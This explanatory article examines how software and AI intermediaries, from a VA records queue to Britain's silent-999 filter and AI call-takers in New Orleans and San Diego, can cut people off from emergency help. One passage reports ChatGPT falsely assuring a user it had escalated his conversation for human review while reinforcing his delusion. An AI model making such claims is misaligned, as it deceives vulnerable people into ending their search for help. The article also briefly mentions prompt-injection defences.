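# Guaranteeing that an AI intermediary cannot cut a person off from help

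## How software comes between a person and help

People in trouble often reach help through software. A program may route their emergency call, filter their message to a platform's staff, or answer them before any human does. When the program goes wrong, the request can be lost without the person or the helpers knowing.

An American case from 2020 and 2021 involved an ordinary hospital records system that used no AI to make decisions. A psychiatrist at a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital in Spokane, Washington, saw a homeless veteran who had recently screened positive for suicide risk, and ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks. The system accepted the order but put it in a holding list called the "unknown queue", which hospital staff could not see, and nobody scheduled the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, the veteran called the Veterans Crisis Line from a park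 and reported a plan to kill himself. The responder called emergency services, and a hospital admitted him.

*The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the VA Office of Inspector General, traces lost orders to a drop-down menu. The menu offered every location in the hospital, including some that the software could not match to the order. A clinician who picked one of those saw the usual sign that the order had gone through, but it went to the unknown queue. More than 11,000 orders went to the queue in about eight months, roughly three quarters of them for radiology. Reviewers assessed 1,286 of the orders and found 149 adverse events, most minor and two major.

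An intermediary is any software that a request must or may pass through on its way from a person to a human helper. The records system was one. An urgent request is a call, message, post or report that a competent human helper would act on at once. The psychiatrist's order is a borderline case, because somebody had to book the veteran's visit but the visit itself didn't have to happen that day. The helpers at issue are rescuers (police, fire and ambulance services), moderators (who decide what happens to posts and reports on a platform), and the people who staff support lines, from suicide hotlines to a company's help desk. The definition of an intermediary includes "may" so that it covers chatbots. A person can always close the chatbot's window and call an ambulance, but if people turn to the chatbot first, what it does with an urgent request matters a good deal.

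Emergency call centers are starting to put AI between callers and rescuers. Many centers are short of staff and get a lot of non-emergency calls, and some now use AI to handle those calls, according to NPR's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026). CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* reports that one AI call-taker, at Lake County 911 in Indiana, handled more than 35,000 calls within months. Other centers use AI on 911 calls that may be emergencies. In Seattle, it prompts fire department dispatchers to send some 911 callers to a nurse line, a practice the city council has scrutinized, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). In New Orleans, AI screens some duplicate calls about car crashes when no call-taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers*.

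### Five ways to lose a request

The most obvious way to lose a request is for a rule or classifier to block it. If neither the sender nor the intended helper finds out, the block is a silent drop. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), the standard for passing messages between mail servers, calls dropping mail without notice "extremely dangerous" and reserves it for messages that are almost certainly fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate. Mail servers traditionally either deliver a message or return it. A returned message delays the sender, but a silent drop leaves them waiting for an answer, and people who are waiting tend not to try another route.

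Delay can do the same damage. Triage, which means sorting requests by urgency to decide who gets help first and from whom, is unavoidable when requests outnumber helpers. But suppose a moderator reads 300 reports a day from the top of a list, and newer reports keep landing above an older one. The moderator will never open the older report, even though nobody blocked it. Deliberate holds can also delay help. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on interrupting AI systems, suggests that law could require an interval before certain irreversible actions take effect, so that an authorized person can step in. Its examples include a communication awaiting release. Such an interval is sensible for an AI agent's bank transfer, but it may itself harm a person calling for help.

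Sometimes the person never sends the request. A chatbot may reply that the symptoms sound minor or that the matter can wait until morning, or it may be easier to talk to than a human helper. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died after confiding suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and keeping them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Such cases are especially hard to count because the helper has no record of a request.

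A false report of delivery is worse in one respect, because it gives the person a reason to stop asking. Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, spent about 300 hours in a conversation in which ChatGPT reinforced his belief that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. When he realized what was happening, ChatGPT's messages repeatedly assured him that it had escalated the conversation within OpenAI, its developer, and that the exchange was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler found these messages so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability, which it had not. OpenAI replied that the exchange involved an earlier version and that it had since improved responses to people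 in distress. The VA's software made the same false report more simply, by showing its usual order screen.

Finally, the equipment can fail. A network can go down, a server can run out of memory, or the model can return an error. Improving the intermediary's judgment doesn't prevent these failures, because they don't result from a judgment about the request.

### Failing open and failing closed

Someone decides in advance what happens to a request when the intermediary breaks or is unsure. The intermediary is fail-open if the request then goes on to a human, and fail-closed if the request is held, refused or ended. These terms are defined from the point of view of the person asking for help, so "open" means open to them.

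Electronic doors are an everyday comparison. *Fail open*, a glossary entry from the training firm Training Camp, notes that those on an escape route must unlock when the power fails, while a control that guards sensitive resources should not grant access to anyone who can crash it.

Security engineers mostly work on systems that should block access when they fail, and their vocabulary reflects it. MITRE's standard catalogue of software weaknesses lists "failing open" as another name for one of them and contrasts it with "failing safe", so "safe" there means closed. Yet Slade (2006), in *Dictionary of Information Security*, notes that people in security sometimes use "fail safe" to mean a tendency to fail open. The US standards agency NIST gives a third meaning in its glossary entry *fail safe*, where a fail-safe system prevents damage to specified data, property and life when something fails,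 even if the failure still compromises security. A contract that requires a crisis line's filter to "fail safe" could therefore lead two competent engineers to build opposite filters. It is better for the contract to state where a request goes if the filter fails.

The underlying fear is that something bad will get in. *Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025) proposes a design to protect language models from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions inside ordinary input. The design treats all incoming data as hostile until it passes validation. Its primary measure of security is the share of attacks that succeed, and it treats the share of legitimate requests wrongly blocked as a usability measure. Those priorities are reasonable for a company chatbot, but on an emergency line, a person may die because their request was wrongly blocked.

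The fear is reasonable, though, because pranksters and automated callers can flood a line that lets everything through and use up the helpers' time. A fail-open design needs some plan for that. It also needs an intermediary that is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, because the rule "if unsure, pass it on" does not catch confident mistakes. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) lists poor calibration among the failures of AI in urgent settings, since a poorly calibrated model can attach high confidence to a very uncertain prediction and so discourage people from intervening when they most need to.

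### What a 99% accurate filter loses

A filter that sorts requests can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss an emergency by treating an urgent request as not urgent (a false negative), or raise a false alarm by treating a non-urgent request as urgent (a false positive). In an invented example, a platform receives a million messages a day, 1% of them are urgent, and its filter is right 99% of the time on urgent and non-urgent messages alike.

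| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter marks as urgent | 9,900 | 9,900 (false alarms) | 19,800 |
| Filter marks as not urgent | 100 (missed emergencies) | 980,100 | 980,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter misses 100 urgent requests a day, or 36,500 a year. Half of the messages it sends to staff are false alarms, which take time away from the urgent ones. The missed requests are also hard to find afterwards, because they make up about one in 9,800 of the messages the filter set aside. An auditor who read 500 of those messages at random would have about a 5% chance of seeing even one urgent request, and would probably conclude that the filter was working well.

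A filter that marks every message as not urgent is also 99% accurate on this traffic, but it misses all 10,000 urgent messages. Buyers should therefore ask for the two error rates separately and multiply each by the expected volume.

Operators can reduce missed emergencies by setting the filter to mark more messages as urgent, but this also increases false alarms. If the change cut missed emergencies to 10 a day but raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%, staff would receive 49,500 false alarms a day instead of 9,900. Unless the platform hired more people, staff would then reach some urgent messages too late.

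### The pass-through property

A different aim is to guarantee that every request of a specified kind reaches a human, whatever the intermediary decides about it. The pass-through property is a precise statement of this guarantee. The intermediary can still label, summarize and order the requests.

A guarantee that certain messages will reach a person has to identify those messages by a simple rule, such as every call to a particular number or every message whose sender pressed a button asking for a person. If the guarantee instead covers "every message that is truly urgent," a classifier has to decide which messages those are, and its mistakes can again cut people off from help. KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* describes a plan by the Salt Lake Valley's emergency center to have an AI assistant answer routine calls to that line while trained dispatchers keep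 answering 911. A rule based on the number dialed covers everyone who calls 911, but not a person having a heart attack who calls the non-emergency line.

The promise also needs a time limit, because without one a place at the bottom of an endless list would satisfy it, and it needs enough staff. No staff could read a million messages a day, but if 2% of senders pressed the button, there would be 20,000 to read, about as many as the filter in the table sends them anyway. The button and the filter can work together as long as the filter can add messages to the button's pile but never remove them. The filter's errors would then affect people who pressed the button only by adding some competition for staff attention. People too ill or too frightened to press it would still depend on the filter.

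An accurate classifier is a weaker aim because detecting an emergency, even perfectly, does not get the person help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports new research which found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer the person to help. Similarly, Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but that nothing connected their signal to the rest of the safety process.

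Emergency-call filters, email monitors, spam filters and chatbots differ in what happens by default, who learns of a failure, and whether another path exists. All three mattered in the VA case, where an order that the software could not match stayed where it was until someone moved it. The hospital's older system did not deliver invalid orders either, but it alerted the clinician and rejected the signature, so the clinician could fix the order immediately.

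Patients were the first to notice a problem with the new system, when they asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. A radiology technician then filed a trouble ticket, four days after the system went live. Clinicians did not get an alert on their own screens until February 2022, sixteen months later. VA's Deputy Secretary blamed the unfulfilled orders mainly on human error, but VA OIG rejected that explanation because the software had accepted the orders and shown them as complete. In June 2022, an official said the queue held an average of 28 orders, but inspectors who checked that morning counted 522. VA paused most rollouts of the records system in April 2023, partly because of patient safety concerns, and planned to resume in April 2026, according to Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026).

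The veteran got help because he had an independent path, a way to reach help that does not run through the same intermediary. In his case, this was a crisis line that did not depend on the hospital's order system. Emergency medical staff want the same arrangement for AI. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), which draws on interviews with them, recommends that AI tools supplement radio channels instead of replacing them, and that crews be able to return to manual documentation if the AI fails. The interviews concerned hypothetical systems, so the recommendations rest on informed opinion, not testing. The law requires less. *The Law of Stop* finds that existing controls on emergency operations and recovery do not require an organization to be able to deliver its service without AI, and that the European Union's AI Act says only that robustness "may" come from redundancy such as backup plans.

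A second route to help is of little use if nobody at the other end understands the request. Brooks also wrote repeatedly to OpenAI's human support staff and described the psychological harm in detail, but the replies he got included advice on personalization settings. He eventually broke free of the delusion with help from another company's chatbot, Google's Gemini.

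## Britain's filter for silent 999 calls

People in Britain call 999 for the police, fire, ambulance and coastguard services. Many of the calls are silent, usually because a phone in somebody's pocket dialed by accident, but occasionally because the caller is hiding from an attacker. Until 2001 silent calls went through to police control rooms, and they made up about 20% of all 999 calls, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2001), the record of Parliament. Since October 2001, a police system called the Silent Solution has filtered them. It relies on an operator, a recording and the caller's keypad, and uses no AI.

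### From the first question to the end of the call

Operators at the telecoms company BT answer 999 calls and ask which service the caller needs. If nobody speaks, the operator may ask the caller to cough or tap the phone. An operator who hears a tap or a suspicious noise can connect the call to the police. If a mobile call has only background noise and the operator can't decide whether it is an emergency, the operator transfers it to a recording.

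The recording lasts 20 seconds. It begins with "you are through to the police" and then tells the caller to press 55, according to a guide for callers on Bath and North East Somerset Council's website. The operator stays on the line and can override the recording. If the caller presses 55, the operator connects them to the local police force. If not, the system instructs the operator to end the call, and nobody notifies the police force.

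This is a fail-closed design, because the call ends when there is doubt. It can also produce a silent drop, since a caller who has hidden the phone may not know that the line has gone dead. The opening words make this worse, because someone who hears only those before pocketing the phone could reasonably believe that the police are listening.

In 2005, operators cut off several silent calls that Farah Noor Adams made in Glasgow while a man stalked her. He raped and murdered her. According to an appendix to Safer Plymouth's *Domestic Homicide Review* (2019), BT flags repeated silent calls made from the same mobile within 30 minutes and connects the third to the police, which only helps people who have the chance to call three times.

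Landline calls don't go through the Silent Solution, because people are less likely to make them by accident. An operator who is in doubt about one connects it to the police. If the caller hangs up, the line may stay open for 45 seconds in case they pick up again, and the call handler should automatically see where the call came from. *T300 Abandoned Call (Landline)* (2016), a flow chart from London's Metropolitan Police, ends with "Pass for deployment" if nobody answers when staff call back after a landline call goes dead.

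So a silent landline call gets through by default and a silent mobile call does not, although an operator may hear exactly the same thing on both. The rules differ because mobiles produce more accidental calls. The mobile rule now applies to most callers, since 77.3% of the 37.7 million emergency calls in 2024 came from mobiles, according to the UK government's *999 and 112*.

### Kerry Power's call

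Kerry Power, 36, worked at a primary school in Plymouth. In the autumn of 2013 she ended her relationship with David Wilder, who refused to accept it and secretly had a key to her house cut. In early December she told Devon and Cornwall Police that he was stalking her, and officers visited her the next day.

At 1:11 a.m. on December 14, Power found Wilder in her home and called 999 from her mobile. She did not speak to the operator. About 30 seconds into the call, the system recorded her saying, "I don't know how you got in but you need to leave." About six seconds later, the call went to the automated message. Power could not hear the instruction to press 55, and the system cut her off. Wilder strangled her while her ten-year-old son slept upstairs. The police learned of the attack later that morning, when Wilder called to confess.

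Power believed that the police would come if she called and stayed silent. Her family says a police officer told her this and explained that the police already had her details. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), could not establish what the officer said, but it was clear that Power did not know about 55, according to the IOPC's *National campaign to raise awareness of the Silent Solution system* (2019). The Safer Plymouth panel, which reviewed the death for the local authorities, concluded that the advice was incorrect. One of Power's friends told the panel that the advice had given Power a lot of confidence.

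The advice was out of date as well as wrong. Before October 2001, her call would have gone to a police control room. Cacciottolo's *When are silent 999 calls cut off?* describes a woman in London whose silent call the police traced in time to catch her attacker, who was convicted in 1991.

In a report published in November 2016, the watchdog found that the force had not followed the guidance on silent calls, and recommended a national review of what forces tell officers and the public. It also asked for better accountability for the system and a review of its effectiveness, according to BBC News' *Call for review of hoax call system after woman's murder*. In 2019 the IOPC launched a campaign to teach people about 55.

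The Safer Plymouth panel was more critical of the design and questioned whether Power's call should have gone to the recording at all, given that her voice was on the line. It pointed out that a person has to look at a phone to find the 5, and that a touchscreen lights up when touched, which could alert an attacker. The panel suggested accepting any key pressed twice, turning up the volume on apparently silent calls, and developing software to alert the operator to voices.

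Hannah Foster, a teenager, secretly called 999 during her abduction in 2003, hoping that the operator would overhear. After her murder, a Metropolitan Police spokesman told Cacciottolo that most accidental calls contain background noise that is very hard to make out, and that Foster's conversation became audible only after forensic experts enhanced the recording. Software that enhances the sound during the call is much more realistic today. But phones in pockets pick up plenty of ordinary conversation, so the software would have to judge what people were saying, and it would sometimes be wrong. It would be safest to let the software pass calls to the police but never end them.

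### What it would cost to pass the calls on

In 2019 the IOPC reported about 20,000 silent calls a day. Operators sent about 5,000 to the recording, and the system detected callers pressing 55 in about 50 of those. The IOPC did not break down the other 15,000. Operators probably ended most of them directly, because the code of practice that Cacciottolo describes allowed this when there was general noise but no speech, on the grounds that the chance of a genuine call was "negligible".

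London's police spend about 15 minutes on a follow-up check for each abandoned call, according to Police Professional's *Just 15 per cent of 999 calls it receives are genuine emergencies*. If the police took all 5,000 calls instead and spent that long on each, they would need 1,250 staff hours a day, or about 156 eight-hour shifts. Divided evenly among the UK's 45 territorial forces, that is three or four extra shifts per force every day.

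This is expensive but not absurd. Abandoned calls made up 22% of the 2.2 million 999 calls covered by London's figures for the year to July 2025, or about 330 staff hours a day. Delay may be the bigger problem. UK police receive about 12 million 999 calls a year, so another 5,000 a day would be an increase of about 15%. Without more staff, people who can speak would wait longer for an answer.

Whether it would be worth it depends on how many of the 4,950 callers who didn't press 55 needed help, and nobody knows. The Metropolitan Police spokesman said in 2008, when the share of callers pressing 55 was about the same, that "only about 0.9% of the silent calls we receive are intentional." That figure counts every call in which the caller didn't press 55 as accidental, which would also include Kerry Power's call.

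The table shows how much depends on the missing number. The shares in the first column are invented.

| Share of the 4,950 who needed help | Urgent requests ended per day | Urgent requests ended per year | Staff hours to find each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 18,000 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 1,800 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 180 | 2,500 |

The 2019 figures are compatible with every row. In London, about 12% of abandoned calls needed a police response, but those calls had already reached the police, some presumably because an operator heard something worrying. The share is probably much lower among calls that the filter ends.

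Checking a random sample would narrow down the share of these calls that are urgent, and would take little staff time. If operators passed on 50 of the 4,950 calls each day, the checks would take about 12.5 staff hours a day nationally and cover some 18,000 calls a year. They should find about 18 urgent requests a year if the true share is 1 in 1,000, and about two if it is 1 in 10,000. The count would be a minimum, because some people in danger could not answer the police. Staff would also have to listen on the open line first, since a ringing phone could give away someone who is hiding.

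### The police chiefs and the coroner

The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) defended the system after the watchdog's report. Its steering group had concluded that the system effectively let people who can't speak contact the police and filtered out accidental calls, according to the NPCC's *Police should review and improve the information given about Silent Solutions* (2016). In October 2016, the Silent Solution and related processes filtered out 750,000 calls, nearly as many as the 800,000 that went to the police. Alan Todd, speaking for the council, added that the system only works if people understand it.

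The coroner in Power's case had written to the Home Secretary that the system was "not fit for purpose". In the letter, which Channel 4 News obtained, the coroner complained that nobody seemed to have audited or monitored the system's effectiveness, and warned of the consequences for vulnerable people, particularly women.

The coroner's argument is stronger. The number of calls filtered out measures the work saved, and would be the same even if hundreds of the callers had been in danger. Todd is right about understanding, but that is also a serious weakness in an emergency system. Even people who have heard of 55 may misunderstand it. In 2023 more than 38,000 people shared a Facebook post that wrongly claimed pressing 55 lets the emergency services trace a caller, according to Full Fact's *Police can’t automatically track your location if you press 55* (2023).

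### Phones that make the call themselves

On a mobile, staying silent without pressing 55 still ends the call, according to the IOPC's *Make Yourself Heard*. People who are deaf or have a speech impairment can use a text relay service, but the IOPC noted in 2019 that they have to register their number beforehand. In early 2025 the government began placing domestic abuse specialists in 999 control rooms, as a minister explained in UK Parliament's *Domestic Abuse* (2025). The specialists can improve the response to a call like Power's only if it reaches the control room.

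Phones have made it easier to call 999, both on purpose and by accident. An Android update issued between October 2022 and February 2023 let users call by pressing the power button five or more times. In June 2023, Devon and Cornwall Police, Power's local force, reported in *Silent 999 calls* that silent calls had risen 25% in four weeks, with 169 before 7 p.m. on one Sunday. *Android update blamed for record number of 999 calls* (Cuthbertson, 2023) reports that police chiefs partly blamed the update for record call volumes across the country, and that Google urged users to switch the feature off until it was fixed. *Oregon's 911 system sees 40% jump in accidental calls* (Foden-Vencil, 2023) reports that a state official tied the latest rise there to Android's SOS features. Cars also accounted for 146,619 of the UK's emergency calls in 2024.

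The power-button shortcut is what someone in Power's position needs, because they can use it without looking at the phone. But if they then stay silent, they may still have to find the 5 on a lit screen. The shortcut also produces accidental calls, which make the filter harder to give up.

Devon and Cornwall Police also said in 2023 that silent calls are "never just ignored", because staff try to call back. This can only apply to calls that reach the force. Staff could not have called Power back, because they did not know she had called.

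### Who can press 55

A mobile caller who presses 55 when prompted gets through to the police whatever the operator thinks of the call, which is a real pass-through property. But like any filter that requires a special action, this one protects only people who know the action and can perform it. Callers must already know about 55 or hear the recording, and then use the keypad without being seen. Those who can't are often in the most danger, such as someone with an attacker in the same room. Publicity can make more people aware of 55, but it doesn't help a caller who can't touch the phone.

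An AI call-taker could easily repeat this mistake, for instance by requiring callers to describe an emergency before connecting them to a person. *New AI system set to triage non-emergency police calls* (Baldock, 2026) describes a planned system that will automatically redirect non-emergency calls to the correct agency. Its designers will have to decide what happens to a caller who says nothing, or says something that makes no sense because somebody else is listening. It is safer to let a special action speed up a call while still putting doubtful calls through to a human, if more slowly. New Orleans' AI for repeated crash calls has the opposite default to Britain's filter.

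Someone still has to act on the calls that get through. Fenton (2026) reports in *Baltimore Police are supposed to check on 911 hang-ups* that police too often don't make these checks. The department has acknowledged problems with how it handled these calls and says it now requires a patrol officer to respond.

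## New Orleans' AI for repeated 911 calls about a crash

Karl Fasold, New Orleans' 911 director, says in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that nearly every car crash in the city brings 20 or more calls to 911. The calls all join one queue, so a person reporting a heart attack can end up waiting behind several drivers who saw the same crash. Since the fall of 2023, Fasold's agency, the Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), has handled some of the repeat calls with an AI tool from Carbyne, a company that makes software for emergency call centers.

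### How the tool handles a call

The AI answers only when every call-taker is busy and the call comes from within 200 meters of a crash that 911 already knows about. It tells the caller that they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at that location. According to OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), if the caller gives any answer but "yes", in any language, the tool returns them to the queue for a human. If the caller says "yes", the AI tells them that 911 is aware of the accident, asks them to stay on the line if they were involved or have more to report, and says that otherwise they may hang up.

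OPCD told Fox News that the tool cannot end a call, send responders or decide how urgent a call is. It is not a large language model like ChatGPT, and it passes callers it can't understand to a human. This is a default-to-human rule, because the tool invites callers to leave the call only after they give one specific answer. Britain's press-55 rule, by contrast, requires callers to take a specific action to stay connected.

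The table sets out what can happen to a call and how an urgent caller could still be lost.

| Situation | What happens to the call | How an urgent caller could be lost | What the caller depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call-taker is free | A human answers | Not through the AI | Fail-open by construction |
| All are busy, no known crash within 200 meters | Human queue | Through a long wait | Fail-open by construction |
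| Caller says "no" or anything else but "yes" | Human queue | Through a long wait | Fail-open by construction |
| Caller is silent or unintelligible | Human queue | The call-taker hears nothing and takes it for an accident | Fail-open by construction, then the call-taker's judgment |
| Caller has a different emergency near the crash | Human queue, if they don't say "yes" | They confuse the two events and say "yes" | Caller's judgment |
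| AI mishears another word as "yes" | Caller hears that they may hang up | They believe help is coming and hang up | Caller's judgment |
| Caller says "yes" and stays on | Human queue | Through a long wait | Fail-open by construction |
| Caller says "yes" and hangs up | The call ends and nobody calls back | They were hurt, or knew something that 911 didn't | Caller's judgment |

The last row matters most. Fasold told Audacy that most people who say "yes" then thank the AI and hang up. The agency doesn't count these as abandoned calls, so staff don't have to call back. People who hang up while waiting in the human queue can still get a callback, so a caller who says "yes" and leaves loses a protection they would have had without the AI.

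Most repeat callers don't need to speak to a human. But the AI asks callers to judge whether they have further information without telling them what 911 already has. Suppose a driver sees a cyclist lying behind a parked van, out of sight of everyone who called earlier. The driver may take "we are aware of the accident" to mean that 911 knows about the cyclist too. An injured passenger could likewise assume that an ambulance is coming, although the AI does ask people involved in the crash to stay on the line. It would be safer for the AI to ask "Is anyone hurt?" as well, and to keep the caller in the queue unless the answer is a clear "no". More callers would then wait for a human, so the tool would save less time.

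A misheard word is less dangerous than it looks because the caller still hears the next message, might notice that it makes no sense, and can stay on the line. The agency trained the tool on local 911 recordings so it would recognize New Orleans accents and street names. An answer such as "yes, but he's not breathing" is harder to classify. Under the rule as OPCD states it, that answer should go to a human, as long as the software waits for the end of the sentence.

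### Other emergencies near the crash

OPCD says it uses the tool only for calls about car crashes, but until the AI answers a call, it has only the caller's location to go on. A circle with a radius of 200 meters covers about 31 acres, or several city blocks, and someone having a stroke in an apartment there would get the same question about the accident. They would have to say "no" or fail to answer, and then wait for a human. This adds a few seconds to the wait they already faced because every call-taker was busy.

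A more serious risk is that the record of the first incident is wrong. On January 1, 2025, a man drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street in a terrorist attack. The AI answered the first two calls and then passed them to a human. The center recorded the attack as a hit-and-run crash for about 20 seconds, Fasold says in GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*.

Those callers reached a human, so the default worked. But if the mistake had lasted, the AI could have kept asking people on the same street about an "accident", and many would reasonably have said "yes". 911 would then have learned that it was an attack only if callers decided to stay on the line.

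It is also unclear why the AI took those calls. Under OPCD's rule, it should answer the first call about an incident only if someone has already reported a crash nearby. There may have been an earlier crash, or the AI may have answered more calls than the rule suggests. GovTech describes it as taking every call from within 200 meters of a crash and doesn't mention busy call-takers, though Fasold does in a federal fact sheet, NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*.

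### What the agency and the vendor have measured

Fasold estimates that the tool saves call-takers at least two hours a day, and that the agency is about 40% short of full staffing. The other performance figures come from the vendor, Carbyne. Its *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls* reports that the tool triaged more than 3,500 "events" in 90 days and cut redundant calls by over 30% among those triaged. Carbyne also reports that distressed callers got an answer up to 40 seconds faster on average, but it doesn't give an error rate.

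The only public evidence on errors comes from the agency. OPCD told Fox News that staff reviewed every call the tool handled in its first three months and found no false positives or false negatives. Presumably this means the tool never misclassified a new emergency as a repeat report, or a repeat report as a new emergency. Reviewing every call is much better than reviewing a sample, and few operators of such systems report doing so.

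Errors could still occur even though the review found none in three months. A common statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit at about three errors every three months, or about 12 a year, with 95% confidence.

The reviewers also could not have caught every kind of error from the recordings. They could hear the tool mistake a "no" for a "yes", but an injured person who says "yes, okay, thank you" and hangs up sounds like any other caller. To find such people, the agency would have to call some callers back, or check callers' numbers against later 911 calls and ambulance records.

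Calling people back would take little staff time. Carbyne's figures work out to roughly 40 events a day, and it estimates that handling six repeat calls takes up to 16 minutes of staff time. If all 40 events were callers who hung up, staff who called back one in ten would spend about 11 minutes a day doing so, out of the two hours the tool saves.

OPCD says its compliance team continues to audit the tool, but it has not published how often the tool wrongly releases callers, how many callers say "yes" and hang up, or how many of those call again. It also has not published whether callers whom the AI returns to the queue keep their original place.

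### The newspaper story of August 2026

Many people first heard of the tool through an inaccurate story in the Shreveport Times, a Louisiana newspaper. *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (Tyler, 2026) described the tool as new and still in testing, and the full headline added "instead of a human". The story explained that callers who said "no" would reach a person, but it left out the 200-meter limit and the condition that every call-taker must be busy. Outlets including the New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar versions, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls*, and worried residents called city council members and the mayor's office.

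The agency replied that it had not replaced any staff with AI and that the reporter had never contacted the agency. It said the tool had been in use for years and handled only one narrow category of calls. In a statement, *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, Fasold wrote that if a call doesn't fit that category, "the default behavior is to send the call to a human." The newspaper published a corrected version on August 10 that included both conditions.

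### AI voice agents on non-emergency lines

Other agencies let AI answer every call, but only on lines other than 911. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office gets nearly 400,000 calls a year on its non-emergency number, about matters such as barking dogs, car break-ins and jail accounts. Dispatchers used to answer them between 911 calls. Since March 2026, an AI voice agent has answered first. It asks what the caller needs, then gives information or routes the call. The agent comes from Hyper, which Motorola Solutions has since acquired.

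The agent should hand a call to a dispatcher immediately if it detects an active emergency, according to East County Magazine's *San Diego County Sheriff’s Department using new AI tool* (2026). It should also do so if it can't understand the request, doesn't support the caller's language, notices something unusual or inconsistent, or gets a request outside its standard procedures. Police in Halton, Ontario, list nearly the same triggers for their Hyper agent in Now Toronto's *Halton police is now using AI to pick up non-emergency calls*.

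Most of these triggers are fail-open. Callers can also ask for a dispatcher, which is a pass-through property. But callers who ask for one, or whose request the AI can't interpret, have to wait. Figueroa (2026), in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*, reports an average hold of 128 seconds for callers whom the agent sent to dispatchers on one day in March. A caller whose emergency the AI can't interpret could therefore wait two minutes or more.

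The remaining danger is that the agent misses an emergency without registering any uncertainty. For example, a caller might describe "bad indigestion" and ask for a clinic's number. The agent could interpret the request correctly and send the number, when a human dispatcher might have asked about chest pain. An agent on a non-emergency line has to recognize emergencies that callers may have missed themselves, while the New Orleans software only has to recognize a "yes".

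Agencies disclose little about how the agents do this. The Pointer's *AI is now screening non-emergency calls to Peel Police* (2026) reports that Peel Regional Police in Ontario, who began using Hyper's agent in the summer of 2026, have given no details of how it classifies calls as emergencies. In Washington state's Tri-Cities, Aurelian's agent passes a call to a dispatcher when it detects frustration, anxiety or certain trigger words, according to a fire battalion chief in *Tri-Cities Put AI on Their Fire Dispatch Line*.

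Arlington County, Virginia, uses a method similar to New Orleans' but more cautious. Its system first tells callers to hang up and dial 911 in an emergency. It then matches the caller's words to a list of common topics, such as storm damage, and asks whether the match is right. If the caller says no, the system transfers them to a human. If the caller says yes, it offers to text a link, and it hangs up only after the caller has accepted and it has sent the link, as Kane, an operations manager for the county, explains in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*. Kane reports 74,601 such interactions in under nine months but gives no figure for missed emergencies.

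The numbers that agencies and vendors do publish mostly measure how many calls never reach a dispatcher. In San Diego, the share was almost 20% after the first week. Motorola Solutions' *How SDSO is using AI to deflect 71% of non-emergency calls* now puts it at 71%, although that figure may include calls that went to staff working from home. The company says the team looked for types of calls that the agent was transferring unnecessarily and wrote new procedures so it could handle them itself.

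This is sensible for questions about jail visits. But one of the safeguards sends a call to a human when it falls outside the standard procedures, so each new procedure reduces the number of calls that safeguard covers. Of the 250,000 non-emergency calls a year that Motorola cites, 71% is about 178,000. If one in 10,000 of those was an emergency that the agent failed to recognize, the dashboard would count about 18 missed emergencies a year as successes.

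### Looking for missed emergencies

No agency or outside researcher appears to have published a rate of missed emergencies for any of these lines. Patrick Watson, who studies policing at the University of Toronto, told The Pointer that the "real danger" is a false negative, in which the call "goes off into the ether". Halton police tested their agent on a wide range of scenarios before launch, but Shion Guha, a data scientist also at the University of Toronto, said the announcement left questions about the results.

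The closest independent evidence comes from a laboratory test of general-purpose voice models. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba play a 911 dispatcher calling back a disconnected number. A crying synthetic caller said that the call was an accident and everything was fine. The US standard for 911 calls requires dispatchers to send someone to check in this situation. All four models ended the call in all five attempts, just as they did when the caller was calm.

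When the researchers asked directly, three of the models could reliably tell that the caller sounded distressed, but they didn't act on it. The researchers then told the models to pay attention to the caller's tone and, in a further version, not to end the call based on the caller's words alone if the tone suggested distress. The models still ended 39 of 40 calls.

The test was small, used artificial speech, and didn't include Hyper's or Aurelian's products, which may have better safeguards. Its scenario was also a 911 callback, not a call to a non-emergency line. But a frightened person who can't speak freely could well call either number and give a harmless reason. Bartelds and colleagues also point out that the failure doesn't show up in a transcript. San Diego records and transcribes its calls, so an auditor there would need to listen to the recordings.

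Human call-takers rely on those sounds. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) reports that staff at an Ohio 911 center prefer voice calls to texts because they can hear distress and background noise. The center had bought an AI system to translate texts to 911, but the supplier had given the staff no evaluation data. When the researchers and their colleagues tried the system, it could read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, although most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. A buyer without test results may not learn of such a gap until it affects someone who needs help.

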